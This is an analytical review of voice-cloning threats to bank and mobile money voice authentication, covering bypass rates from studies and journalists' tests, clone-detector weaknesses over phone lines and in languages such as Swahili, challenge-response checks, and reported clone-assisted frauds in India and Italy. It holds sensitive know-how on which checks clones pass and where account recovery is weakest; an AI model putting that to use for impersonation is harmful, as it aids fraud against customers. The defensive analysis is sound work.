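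*InterBias-SV* (2026) points the same way, but less clearly. It tested 12 speaker models on between 60,000 and 120,000 comparisons per condition. Their average equal error rate was already 24.1 per cent on real speech, far worse than any operator could accept, and the models differed widely. On speech from two text-to-speech cloning systems, the average rose to between 31 and 53 per cent depending on the condition, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. On speech from one voice-conversion system, however, it fell slightly, to 22.5 per cent. Some clones are poor, and a test that relies on one will make the voice check look safer than it is.

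These tests all used speaker verification alone. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review, argues that speaker verification can be so vulnerable to generated speech that it needs a clone detector alongside it. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined the two for the WildSpoof research competition in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*. Their system had an equal error rate of 2.08 per cent when it had to reject both ordinary impostors and clones. That is far better than verification alone did in the other tests, but they also found that their detector did worse on data unlike its training data.

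None of these tests used real telephone calls. The nearest substitute is ASVspoof 5, the latest test collection in a long-running series of research competitions. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the organisers ran genuine and generated speech through a range of compression software to imitate transmission and storage. The evaluation set covers sixteen kinds of attack. This compression reproduces some of the effects of a phone line, but a cheap handset in a noisy market adds considerably more distortion and noise.

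### Earlier studies

Before cloning, impostors had to rely on mimicry, which was not very effective. Kamel and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which professional impersonators raised a system's false acceptance rate only from 9.03 to 11.61 per cent. Two years later, another team used a commercial voice-morphing tool and a few minutes of each target's speech, and the verification systems accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the morphed samples. Evidence against relying on voice alone had therefore already been published when Safaricom launched Jitambulishe, although the tools were harder to get than they are now.

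*Hello, It's Me* (2021) examined whether publicly available tools for deep-learning speech synthesis, the method behind today's cloning systems, could fool speaker recognition already in use. It listed bank phone lines among the services at risk and concluded that both people and machines needed new defences.

The success rate of a voice-cloning attack can depend heavily on the system it targets. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (2023) describes an attack designed to get past both speaker verification and clone detectors. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time with a single four-second attempt and over 40 per cent of the time within thirty seconds. Against some less sophisticated systems, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time after six attempts.

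*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested clones of ten volunteers' voices against a research model and consumer products. Every type of clone passed the research model. No clone made with a service's "instant" mode activated Siri or Bixby, the assistants on Apple and Samsung phones, which listen for their owner saying a set phrase. This is the best published reason to doubt that Hong and colleagues' rates would hold for a commercial product, but the study is three years old and instant cloning has improved a great deal since.

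### Journalists who tested their own accounts

The first well-known test of a bank's voice recognition used a human imitator rather than software. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled his voice, and his non-identical twin got into the account by imitating him over the phone. According to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*, HSBC called the service "a very secure method of authenticating customers" and said it would review ways to make the system more sensitive.

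In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, used a clone made from about five minutes of his speech to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The bank's system, which also asked for his date of birth, rejected the clone several times before accepting it. Cox could then see his balances and recent transactions. Lloyds had told customers on its website that a voice, like a fingerprint, was unique to them. The bank responded that the voice check was optional and safer than security questions, and that it used several layers of protection against fraud. It also said that it was deploying countermeasures, that it knew of no case in which a synthetic voice had been used to defraud its customers, and that voice checks had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud.

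A reporter at Guardian Australia repeated the experiment soon afterwards on government services. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that a voice cloned from four minutes of recorded speech passed the voice check used by Centrelink, the country's benefits service, and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, stated on its website that the system included liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is speaking. The Guardian did not say how many attempts the reporter needed, so the check's failure rate is unknown.

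Both Australian services seem to have kept their voice checks. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), dated 23 January, still covers callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint by phone. The ATO's website also tells callers that its system analyses up to 120 characteristics of a voice and that this, with other security elements, makes it very difficult for someone else to mimic their voiceprint and access their information. Services Australia's undated page *Create your voiceprint* invites Centrelink customers to enrol by repeating a set phrase three times, much as Jitambulishe does.

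The most recent of these tests, from late 2024, is by the BBC's Shari Vahl. *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports that a specialist cloned her voice from a radio interview and that the clone passed the voice checks at both Santander and Halifax. She later repeated the test from her kitchen with the same result. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice checks and that it made further checks depending on the customer's request. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, gave a statement almost identical to the one Lloyds had given Vice.

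One success with one voice is not enough to estimate a bypass rate, and a reporter whose clone kept failing would probably not have published a story. But the reporters' tests included conditions that the laboratory studies left out, including an ordinary phone call, a commercial product and any other defences the institution was running. They are also the closest published match to an operator's customer-care line, because the British banks asked every customer for the same fixed phrase. In the replies that the reporters quoted, none of the banks committed to stop using voice verification.

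### Does a bypass rate overstate the danger?

Banks and their suppliers respond to these results by pointing out that a deployed service can also check whether the call comes from the customer's registered number, whether the handset is familiar and whether the caller behaves as the customer usually does. They argue that a fraudster has to pass all of these checks, so the bypass rate for the voice model is an upper bound on the rate of account takeover.

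If a clone passes the voice check with probability v, and a caller who has passed it then gets through the remaining checks with probability c, the chance of a takeover on that call is v × c, which can never exceed v. For example, if v is 56.2 per cent and c is 5 per cent (an invented figure), the chance is 2.8 per cent.

That reasoning is sound, but the bound holds only if v was measured on the product in question, with clones as good as the fraudster's. A rate measured on a research model does not limit the rate for a different model, which might do better or worse. The bound also applies only to a single call. If each try were independent, a clone with a 10 per cent chance of passing would have a 47 per cent chance of passing at least once in six tries. In practice the tries are not fully independent, because a poor clone tends to keep failing, but Cox did get in after several failures.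 The number of failed matches a service allows before it locks the voice check may matter as much as the quality of its software.

Evidence for the other layers is thin. Santander's automated system told Vahl that she was calling from her registered number, and she points out that a criminal would have needed her phone, unlocked. She did not report trying from another number, which would have shown how much protection that check added. The second check Cox faced was a date of birth, which he notes is often easy to find. For the behavioural checks, the public has only the banks' claims. Kamel and colleagues write that banks and call-centre operators rarely publish internal audits, and that they themselves had to rely on the trade press and similar sources for information on deployed systems.

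The statements that no fraud has occurred are also weaker than they sound. When a clone succeeds, the bank's records show a customer who passed the voice check. The bank learns otherwise only if the victim complains and somebody traces the loss back to the call. Lloyds may still be right that voice checks reduced fraud overall, since they replaced questions that many fraudsters could answer. But a check can reduce ordinary fraud and still offer little protection against cloned voices, and Lloyds made its claim in early 2023, when cloning took more effort than it does now.

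A caller can also do harm without taking over an account. A woman told Vahl's programme that a caller had claimed to be from her bank, and that she trusted him because he knew her transactions. The journalists used a cloned voice to reach this sort of information, such as balances and recent payments.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took the opposite view from the banks in July 2025. He said it was crazy for financial institutions to accept a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money, because "AI has fully defeated that" (Fortune, 2025). The tests do not quite support "fully", since between 17 and 57 per cent of the clones in Hong and colleagues' experiment failed, even against a model with no clone detector. The tests do support his advice against moving money on the strength of a voice alone, and the banks nearly concede this by stressing their other layers of security. The debate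 was still going on in October 2026, when Italian banks explained their countermeasures against cloned voices in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026).

### What is known about mobile money

There appears to be no public test of cloned speech against a mobile money operator's voice service, such as Jitambulishe or Vodacom Tanzania's SautiPass. The operators may have run tests privately, as a supplier would normally want to, so the absence of published failures is no evidence that the services resist clones.

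The argument that voice is only one layer of security fits an ordinary mobile money call reasonably well. A customer who calls about a forgotten PIN is usually using the registered SIM, and the operator can confirm this more easily than any bank because it runs the network. A cloned voice alone would therefore not be enough to impersonate the customer.

When a customer reports a lost phone, the call has to come from another number and handset, so the two strongest layers of authentication cannot help. In 2025, Safaricom's rules for Jitambulishe let customers who had passed extra vetting replace a SIM by voice. Unless Safaricom applies checks that it doesn't describe, the share of fraudulent SIM requests that end in a takeover could be close to the share that get past the voice model.

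Without much expense, an operator could measure how often cloned voices pass its own verification system. It would need a few hundred consenting customers, calls over its own network in the languages they speak, and up-to-date clones of their voices. If none of 300 customers' clones passed, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for clones of that quality was below about 1 per cent. If dozens passed, it would know to stop using voice verification to approve SIM replacements. It could publish only the pass rate, which would tell customers what they need to know and be of very little use to fraudsters.

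## Can software detect a cloned voice on a phone line?

Clone detectors identify most machine-made speech correctly when a test resembles their training data. Their error rates vary with language and recording conditions, and rise sharply when the speech comes from a generator they were not trained on. Phone lines also make detection harder, but developers can train for them more easily than for generators that appear later. Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms in a call centre where almost every caller is genuine.

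### What a detector learns

Developers train a clone detector on labelled recordings of human and machine-made speech. In most recent detectors, a large neural network already trained on ordinary speech turns a sound into a detailed numerical description, and a small classifier turns that description into a score. The developers adjust the detector until human recordings score high and machine-made ones score low. Speech that scores above a set threshold passes, as in speaker verification.

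Because this training does not define what makes speech human, the detector picks up whatever best separates the human recordings from the cloned ones. This is often a faint trace that a particular generator leaves in the sound. If the human recordings came from a different source, it may even be an irrelevant difference, such as the microphone. A generator that works differently leaves different traces, which the detector has not learned to recognize.

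In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) found that detectors' accuracy depended much more on the training recordings than on the classifier. They built 96 detectors by combining four speech networks, four classifiers and six training collections, and tested each on 13 collections. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to flag the same share of human speech as the share of machine-made speech it misses. The average stayed between 30.3 and 31.1 per cent across classifiers, but ranged from 22.3 to 50.8 per cent across training collections. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Detectors trained on a widely used 2019 collection averaged 1.8 per cent on that collection's own test speech and 44.9 per cent on speech from a newer kind of generator. Detectors trained on the newer kind averaged 8.6 per cent on it.

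### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues, whose cloned voices often passed speaker verification, also tested whether a detector could stop these voices. They trained it on 30 of their 50 Mandarin speakers, tuned it on ten more and tested it on the remaining ten.

| Test | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- |
| New speakers, same three generators as in training | 0.83% |
| Eight generators absent from training | 24.84% |
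| Same three generators, with background noise | 16.24% |
| Same, after training on noisy speech | 2.55% |

The test with eight new generators used only 326 clips. The detector wrongly flagged about 39 of the 157 human clips and passed about 42 of the 169 machine-made ones. Allowing only for chance in so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 18 to 32 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than twenty times the error rate on familiar generators. The new clips probably also differed from the training speech in other ways, such as recording quality, which may explain some of the increase.

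A larger study, *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding. It ran three detectors on speech from 164 generators. The average error was about 10 per cent, but on the hardest generator for each kind of human speech it averaged between 64 and 87 per cent, depending on the detector. An error above 50 per cent means the detector tended to rate the machine's speech as more human than the real recordings. Since impostors choose their generator, an operator should give the worst case at least as much weight as the average.

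Background noise was much easier to deal with. In Hong and colleagues' test, the noise had a tenth of the power of the speech, and training on artificially distorted recordings removed most of the damage. This training also improved the result on clean speech, to 0.53 per cent. Developers can imitate noise in training, but not generators that do not exist yet. Hong and colleagues write that new designs appear monthly, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

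### What the error rates mean for a call centre

No operator seems to have published real figures, so suppose that one takes 100,000 calls a day and 20 of them use a cloned voice. The table applies Hong and colleagues' two error rates to all of the calls, and then only to 2,000 calls about account recovery, assuming that all 20 clones are among them.

| Calls checked | Error rate | Genuine callers flagged | Clones caught |
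| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100,000 | 0.83% | about 830 | 20 |
| All 100,000 | 24.84% | about 24,800 | 15 |
| 2,000 recovery calls | 0.83% | about 16 | 20 |
| 2,000 recovery calls | 24.84% | about 490 | 15 |

In the first row, only about one alert in 42 concerns a clone, although the detector is right more than 99 per cent of the time. There are so many genuine callers that the tiny share wrongly flagged far outnumbers the clones. In the second row, about one alert in 1,650 concerns a clone. If call-centre staff spent three minutes on each alert, which is also an assumption, checking the alerts would take about 42 hours of work a day in the first row and about 1,240 in the second.

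Staff who get 41 false alarms for every cloned voice will probably start to dismiss the alerts. If the operator blocked flagged callers automatically, it would turn away 830 genuine customers a day even with the better detector. Many of them would be calling because they were already locked out, and some would have no other formal account. An alert is a reasonable basis for asking for another proof of identity, but not for refusing service.

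Checking only the recovery calls helps a great deal, because more than half of the alerts would then be correct at the low error rate. The operator could also change the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more clones. Neither measure is enough to make a detector reliable if it is wrong a quarter of the time.

These calculations also treat every customer alike, but real detectors work better for some people than for others. Kwok and colleagues paired their generators with nine kinds of human speech. The average error was about 1 per cent when the human speech was news sentences read aloud, and between 12 and 22 per cent when it was interviews, some of which probably took place in noisy public areas. A call from a market is more like the interviews than the news readings.

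The customer's sex can matter too. One of El Kheir and colleagues' detectors, trained on the 2019 collection, had an error rate of 25.7 per cent for women and 18.3 per cent for men. After training on a collection in which about 81 per cent of the recordings were of women, the same design did slightly worse for men than for women. With an overall rate of 0.83 per cent, or about one false alarm in every 120 calls, most customers might never trigger a false alarm while a few trigger one on nearly every call.

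### Detectors in Swahili, Hindi and Arabic

Most detectors have been trained on little speech in the main languages of mobile money users. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 collections that researchers use to train and test detectors. Twenty-five covered a single language, mostly English or Chinese. Many collections also reuse the same human recordings, so a detector that does well on a supposedly new collection may have been trained on some of the same speech.

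Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran the widest language test so far in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*. They generated 2,732 hours of speech in 66 languages with 24 freely available systems and tested 11 public detectors on it. They set one threshold for each detector using other speech collections, then measured the share of machine-made clips it caught. The table gives the range across the 11 detectors for some of the languages, with English for comparison.

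| Language | Lowest share caught | Middle detector | Highest share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.8% | 12.9% | 93.3% |
| Swahili | 0.2% | 28.1% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 6.6% | 98.2% |
| Nepali | 0.1% | 26.9% | 99.9% |
| Marathi | 1.4% | 66.3% | 99.8% |
| Indonesian | 0.0% | 2.8% | 100.0% |

The high detection rates are less impressive than they look, because Borodin and colleagues included no human speech in these languages and so could not count false alarms. The detector that caught 99.6 per cent of the Swahili clips had an equal error rate of about 41 per cent on the collections used to set its threshold, meaning it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the human speech there. The four detectors with the lowest error rates on those collections each caught fewer than one in ten of the Swahili clips.

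The results don't show that detectors fail in less-studied languages. The middle detector caught more in Swahili, where all the clips came from one generator, than in English. Borodin and colleagues write that several detectors got noticeably worse in languages with little recorded speech, but by their own averages, ten of the 11 caught a larger share in those languages than across all 66. This is likely because the newest and most natural generators cover the big languages, while smaller languages often have only older systems.

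To separate the two effects, Borodin and colleagues compared pairs of languages while keeping the generator and detector the same. One detector's catch rate differed by 75 percentage points between Hindi and Odia, another Indian language. This is evidence that something besides the generator matters, but it may not be the language itself. Each language used the generator's default voice, so changing the language also changed the speaker and probably the recordings used to create the voice. The published pairs were also the most striking ones.

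El Kheir and colleagues found that error rates in Swahili varied widely with the speech network a detector was built on. Among detectors trained on the 2019 English collection, those built on one network had error rates of 14.5 to 15.8 per cent in Swahili, and those built on two others had about 2 per cent. The network that did worst in Swahili was the best of the four on average across the 13 test collections. One of the two that did well in Swahili had an error rate of about 58 per cent on a large mixed test, which is worse than guessing. A detector that does that badly on a mixed test but makes few errors in Swahili has probably picked up something peculiar to the Swahili clips. An operator in Kenya or Tanzania could not safely choose a detector by either its overall ranking or its Swahili score.

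The same study has the best evidence against simply training on local speech. Detectors trained on one Chinese collection did no better than guessing on other Chinese speech, with an average error of 50.6 per cent. Detectors trained on the newer kind of generator had an average error of 28.4 per cent on the same tests. El Kheir and colleagues attribute this to differences in synthesis methods between the Chinese collections.

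*Bridging the SEA Gap* (Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of speech in six Asian languages (Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese). A detector trained on English and Chinese had an error rate of 6.76 per cent on data similar to its training data and 28.13 per cent on the benchmark. Adding recordings in the six languages to the training data reduced the same design's error rate to 15.74 per cent, and a new design reached 2.78 per cent. The new design took 1.21 seconds on average, against 12.32 for a much larger system, which is an advantage during a live call.

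Chetia Phukan and colleagues attribute the initial failure mainly to language. But their test also changed the sources of the human recordings and the software used to make the fakes, so it cannot show how much each of the three contributed. The team made the fakes by running real recordings through the kind of compression software used in many modern generators, not by cloning anyone's voice. The benchmark is better evidence that local training data helps than that language caused the failure.

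Arabic offers a cleaner test of how language affects detection. *ArFake* (Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of eight dialects from a single collection and generated fakes in all of them with the same systems. Its best detector had an equal error rate of 4.88 per cent and classified 96.9 per cent of clips correctly. When the detector was trained on seven dialects and tested on the eighth, accuracy fell to between 88.5 and 93.5 per cent, depending on which dialect was left out.

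Elsetohy and colleagues also report about 98 per cent accuracy on a generator new to the detector, which seems to contradict Hong and colleagues. But 12 native speakers rated that generator the least natural of the four, at 1.70 out of 5. The most natural scored 3.72 and was the hardest to detect.

These results suggest that language affects detection, but usually less than the generator does. Hong and colleagues' detector, trained only on Mandarin, had error rates of 3.48 and 4.59 per cent on two English collections with older fakes, far below its 24.84 per cent on new generators. It is still unclear whether this holds for most African languages. Swahili is the only African language among Borodin and colleagues' 66, and none of the benchmarks covers Hausa or Yoruba.

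### What a phone line removes

Research recordings usually contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Landline and older mobile calls usually carry only 300 to 3,400 hertz, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). These calls lose more than half of the frequency range in the recordings, along with any traces a voice generator left there. Calls over 4G and 5G can carry about 50 to 7,000 hertz.

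The network also compresses what remains with software called a codec. Phone codecs preserve what a listener needs to understand the words, which doesn't include the traces left by voice synthesis. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) suggests that one common mobile codec may treat these traces as noise and suppress them.

Compression can also cause a detector to classify real voices as artificial. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two codecs running at low data rates mainly made it harder to recognize human speech as human. These were neural codecs, a newer type than those used on ordinary phone calls, but if phone codecs had a similar effect, more genuine customers would be wrongly flagged as fakes.

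A detector trained without phone audio can be much less accurate on phone calls than on uncompressed speech. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) tested a system trained without compressed speech. Its error rate was 3.97 per cent on uncompressed speech, 32.45 per cent on speech sent through the telephone network and 41.85 per cent with the codec of early digital mobile phones. The last two rates varied by more than ten points between training runs but stayed far above the first. In the Russian benchmark in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), the best detector for each condition had an error rate of 13.3 per cent with a common mobile codec, 23 to 24 per cent with landline codecs and 29.2 per cent with added noise.

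Hong and colleagues concluded that their detector would be reliable in settings such as phone banking, because its error rate stayed below 1 per cent on compressed clips. But they compressed the clips with the music formats MP3 and OGG at 100 kilobits per second or more, while one of the phone codecs in current benchmarks uses 8 kilobits per second, so this result is little evidence for their conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, since one of the English collections in their language test contained speech with telephone compression.

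The ASVspoof 5 competition tests how well trained detectors can spot fake speech, including over phone lines. According to *Spooftral* (2026), it provides eight generators for training and eight others for development, then uses 16 new ones in the final test. The test speech comes in 12 conditions, including low-bandwidth phone codecs and real telephone and Bluetooth devices. *ASVspoof 5* (2026), the organisers' account of the results, reports that many of the 53 teams did well, but that performance fell when the fakes had been altered to mislead detectors and when the speech had passed through neural codecs.

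Newer systems have done much better on the same test. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.60 per cent. The rate varied only from 2.88 to 4.48 per cent across codecs, but from 0.48 to 7.74 per cent across generators. Once a system handles compression, most of the remaining difficulty comes from particular generators.

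The best result comes from a vendor. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), published in November, reports an error rate of 0.14 per cent overall and 0.13 per cent with the codec used for 2G and 3G calls. In the example of 100,000 calls a day, 20 of them clones, a rate of 0.14 per cent would mean about 140 false alarms, which a call centre could manage. This makes it hard to argue that cloned voices cannot be detected over a phone line.

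An operator should still not expect 0.14 per cent on its own lines. The speech in ASVspoof 5 is all English, and its generators date from 2024 or earlier. By late 2026 a commercial developer has had two years to learn from similar ones, so the test no longer measures how a detector handles new generators. Podonos, which runs an independent benchmark, has made phone versions of its 4,524 test clips and keeps their labels secret. It also scores each detector at its normal threshold and counts false alarms and missed fakes separately, which gives an operator the figures it needs. As of November it had published no results for the phone versions.

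### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Staff can also make a clone easier to detect with a challenge-response check, in which they ask the caller to speak in a way that cloning software handles badly. The check needs no voiceprint, so an operator could use it with customers who never enrolled.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 such tasks, including whispering a sentence and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. One hundred people made 18,600 recordings, from which voice-conversion software produced 1.6 million clones. The researchers' software scored each recording on whether the speaker had done the task, whether the words were intelligible and how natural the speech sounded. They kept the ten tasks that best exposed the clones.

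The main measure was the probability that the software would rate a randomly chosen clone as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording, where guessing gives 50 per cent. It was 56.0 per cent for ordinary speech and averaged 88.7 per cent for the ten tasks. The software could therefore barely detect clones from ordinary sentences, but did much better with a single unusual one. On a smaller set with equal numbers of clones and genuine recordings, the software was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Seeing its verdict raised human listeners' accuracy from 72.6 to 79.4 per cent, but when a listener was right and the software wrong, the listener switched to the software's answer in 29.8 per cent of cases.

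An accuracy of 87.7 per cent is low for a call centre. If the error rate were the same for clones and genuine callers, checking the 2,000 recovery calls in the earlier example would flag about 240 genuine customers. The tasks make more sense as an extra check on callers who have already raised some suspicion than as a routine one.

Each task takes an honest caller about six seconds. Most participants said they were willing or very willing to do each of the ten, but they were study volunteers, and a customer with a blocked account may be less willing to whisper to a stranger. Across all 20 tasks, human reviewers judged that participants had complied in about 86 per cent of the recordings they checked. Mittal and colleagues say a fair system would need different thresholds for people with speech impediments.

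The study is also a poor fit for basic phones. Three of the ten best tasks require a second device to play a sound, and the researchers left these out of their smartphone recordings as unrealistic. Participants read their sentences from a screen, whereas a customer on a basic phone would have to repeat a sentence after hearing it, in a language the study may not have covered. The recordings kept frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. A phone line with a narrower range may not carry a whisper clearly enough for the software to judge it, and the researchers did not test this.

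It is doubtful that such tasks will keep working. An earlier team recommended a set of tasks after testing them on older cloning software, but when Mittal and colleagues tried nine of them on a newer system, six no longer helped. They argue that some task will always defeat cloning, because the software does not model the physics of the human vocal tract. That is a conjecture, and it is of little help to an operator, who has to choose particular tasks and train staff to use them when those tasks may stop working, as the six did.

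Their own ten tasks have been tested against only three voice-conversion systems, none of them commercial and the most advanced dating from 2023. Conversion has since become faster, which is the improvement that matters most on a live call. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) notes that real-time systems can now convert a voice with a delay of under a tenth of a second. Nobody appears to have published a test of the ten tasks against current systems, so an operator that wanted to use the tasks would first have to test them over its own lines, and repeat the test as new systems appeared.

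## Which frauds with cloned voices have been reported, and how common are they?

In most reported frauds with cloned voices, the caller sounds like somebody the victim knows, and the victim sends the money from their own phone with their own PIN. No public case seems to involve a clone passing a mobile money operator's speaker verification. Nobody has a reliable count of these frauds, and the percentages most often quoted by police bodies and newspapers measure something else.

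### Calls from a familiar voice

Seth (2026), in the opinion column *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes an incident reported in August 2026. A 67-year-old man in Kolkata took a call from somebody who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said that a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called. Seth's only evidence that the voice was cloned is that the victim recognised it.

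NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice, Dupe Indore Teacher* reports that on 6 January 2026 a schoolteacher named Smita, in the central Indian city of Indore, took a call that seemed to come from her cousin. The caller said he needed money for a friend's heart surgery, and she paid 97,500 rupees. When she rang back, the caller had blocked her, and the next morning her cousin told her he had not called.

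Two more Indian cases follow the same pattern. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes a 50-year-old security guard who thought he was helping a friend. Lokmat Times' *AI Voice Scam in Mumbai* describes a trader in Juhu whose brother lives in the United States.

| Place and date | Whose voice the victim heard | Loss | How the victim paid | Grounds for suspecting a clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
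| Kolkata, reported August 2026 | Acquaintance | Rs 95,990 | Transfer | Victim recognised the voice |
| Indore, January 2026 | Cousin | Rs 97,500 | Four payments by QR code | Police inferred it from the likeness |
| Bhopal, October 2026 | Friend | Rs 35,000 | Three payments by QR code | Described only as suspected |
| Mumbai (Juhu) | Brother | Rs 50,000 | Bank transfer | Voice closely resembled the brother's |

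The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI, also lists the case of a 68-year-old businessman from another part of Mumbai. He lost 80,000 rupees in 2024 after a caller claimed to be from the Indian embassy in Dubai.

In all four cases in the table, the customer approved the payment on their own phone. The bank's checks worked as intended, because they verify the payer's identity, not the reason for the payment. A clone detector in the bank's call centre would not have helped, since the fraudster never called the bank. These were bank payments, but the same deception would work on mobile money.

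Public reports from Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Tanzania, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines seem to include few or no voice-cloning frauds with a date, a sum and a police complaint. A well-known deepfake fraud in Uganda used a video of a public figure to promote a false investment scheme, and did not involve calls in a familiar voice. Differences in press coverage may partly explain the gap. Indian newspapers report small cyber frauds city by city and in English, whereas a similar loss in a Tanzanian town might be reported only on local radio, or not at all.

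OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Fraud Scheme in Indonesia* (2026) reports that authorities in Tangerang, near Jakarta, warned residents that fraudsters were cloning voices from silent phone calls and using them to deceive the victims' acquaintances. The warning named no victim. The entry, in a monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary and classifies the scheme as leading directly to harm. That may be right, but a public warning is much stronger evidence that officials were worried than that anyone lost money.

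### Were the voices really cloned?

The Indore case is the best documented of the Indian ones, but even there the evidence is indirect. NDTV reported that police thought it could be the state's first confirmed case. Rajesh Dandotiya, a senior officer, said that the voice was exactly like the cousin's and that this "strongly indicates" the use of AI, but he was relying on the victim's judgment of the voice.

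Smita had not spoken to her cousin for almost two years when, during dinner with her family, she got a call from a number that closely resembled his. In the Juhu case, the caller's profile showed a photograph of the brother. Both victims had reason to expect a particular person before they heard much of the voice, so the voice only had to be close enough not to raise doubt. A human caller of the right age and accent might have been convincing enough. People who later learn that a call was fake and read about voice cloning may also remember the voice as a closer match than it was.

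Some of these calls probably did use cloned voices, but nobody can tell which. Cloning is now so cheap that a fraudster with a recording of the cousin would have had little reason not to clone the voice.

Better evidence would be a recording of the call, cloning software on a suspect's computer, or a confession. Private calls usually aren't recorded. Even when a recording exists, running a clone detector on phone audio might not establish whether the voice was cloned.

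Police appear to examine very few of these calls closely. NDTV reported that people in Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Indore and Bhopal, lost more than 10.5 billion rupees to cyber fraud between May 2021 and July 2025. In that time police registered 1,193 cases and filed charges in 585. For India as a whole, Seth gives 2.8 million complaints and losses of about 225 billion rupees in 2025, or roughly 80,000 rupees per complaint. At that average, the losses in Madhya Pradesh would correspond to some 130,000 complaints, about a hundred for every registered case, though the comparison is rough.

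News reports also use the term "voice cloning" loosely. The Star's *Scammers are using AI to clone kids' voices and fool parents* (2024) gives a case from Inner Mongolia as an example, but there the fraudster used face-swapping software on a video call to pose as the victim's friend, and the victim transferred 4.3 million yuan. The same article, from February 2024, quotes a Delhi police officer, Manish Kumar Mishra, who said that cloning cases were "not very frequent" but had recently increased, and that police were still trying to understand how criminals made the voices. His remains one of the few public statements about frequency by an officer who handles such complaints.

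### Bank executives and call-centre staff

The largest reported loss comes from Italy and did not involve mobile money. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) describes the message as a request for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the cloned voice was that of a well-known business lawyer, not Messina's, and about €95 million left the country.

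Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reported that most of the transfers went to China and Hong Kong. Banks working together across borders recovered part of the money, but at least €36 million, which the fraudsters had converted into cryptocurrency, was still missing in September. Molesini later resigned, citing personal reasons. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) likewise states as fact that a cloned voice, along with messages and e-mails, helped persuade him. All four outlets published on 25 September, seven months after the event, so they may well have drawn on the same account and should not count as four separate confirmations.

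The lawyer's voice seems to have served as corroboration, since a call from a known lawyer about the same deal makes a chief executive's written request harder to doubt. In an earlier Italian fraud, fraudsters asked prominent business owners to pay ransoms for journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East, and similarly used an AI-generated imitation of the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to make the story more believable. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reported that investigators found nearly €1 million in the Dutch bank accounts of two suspects.

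These frauds were aimed at targets rich enough to justify days of preparation. They are more like the Indian cases than an attack on a call centre. In both countries, the voice belonged to someone the victim recognised, and the victim had the authority to send the money.

There appears to be no public case in which a cloned voice deceived call-centre staff at a mobile money operator. However, INTERPOL (2026) wrote in its African cyberthreat assessment of June 2026 that attackers could easily hijack a SIM card, often through social engineering of operators' customer service staff. It did not connect this to cloned voices and had no obvious reason to, since staff check a caller's answers and not the voice.

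### Speaker verification

No published police report, court case or company statement seems to describe a criminal using a cloned voice to pass an operator's voice check, such as Safaricom's Jitambulishe or Vodacom Tanzania's SautiPass. In the known cases where a cloned voice got past a deployed system, reporters were testing their own accounts.

This is weak reassurance, for the same reason as the British banks' statements that they knew of no such fraud. The man in Kolkata heard the voice and could ask the real Ajoy about it. But when a fraudster recovers a customer's account by imitating them, the customer never hears the call and would naturally describe what happened as a SIM swap. If Safaricom still keeps voiceprints and no recordings, there may be nothing to examine after a disputed recovery.

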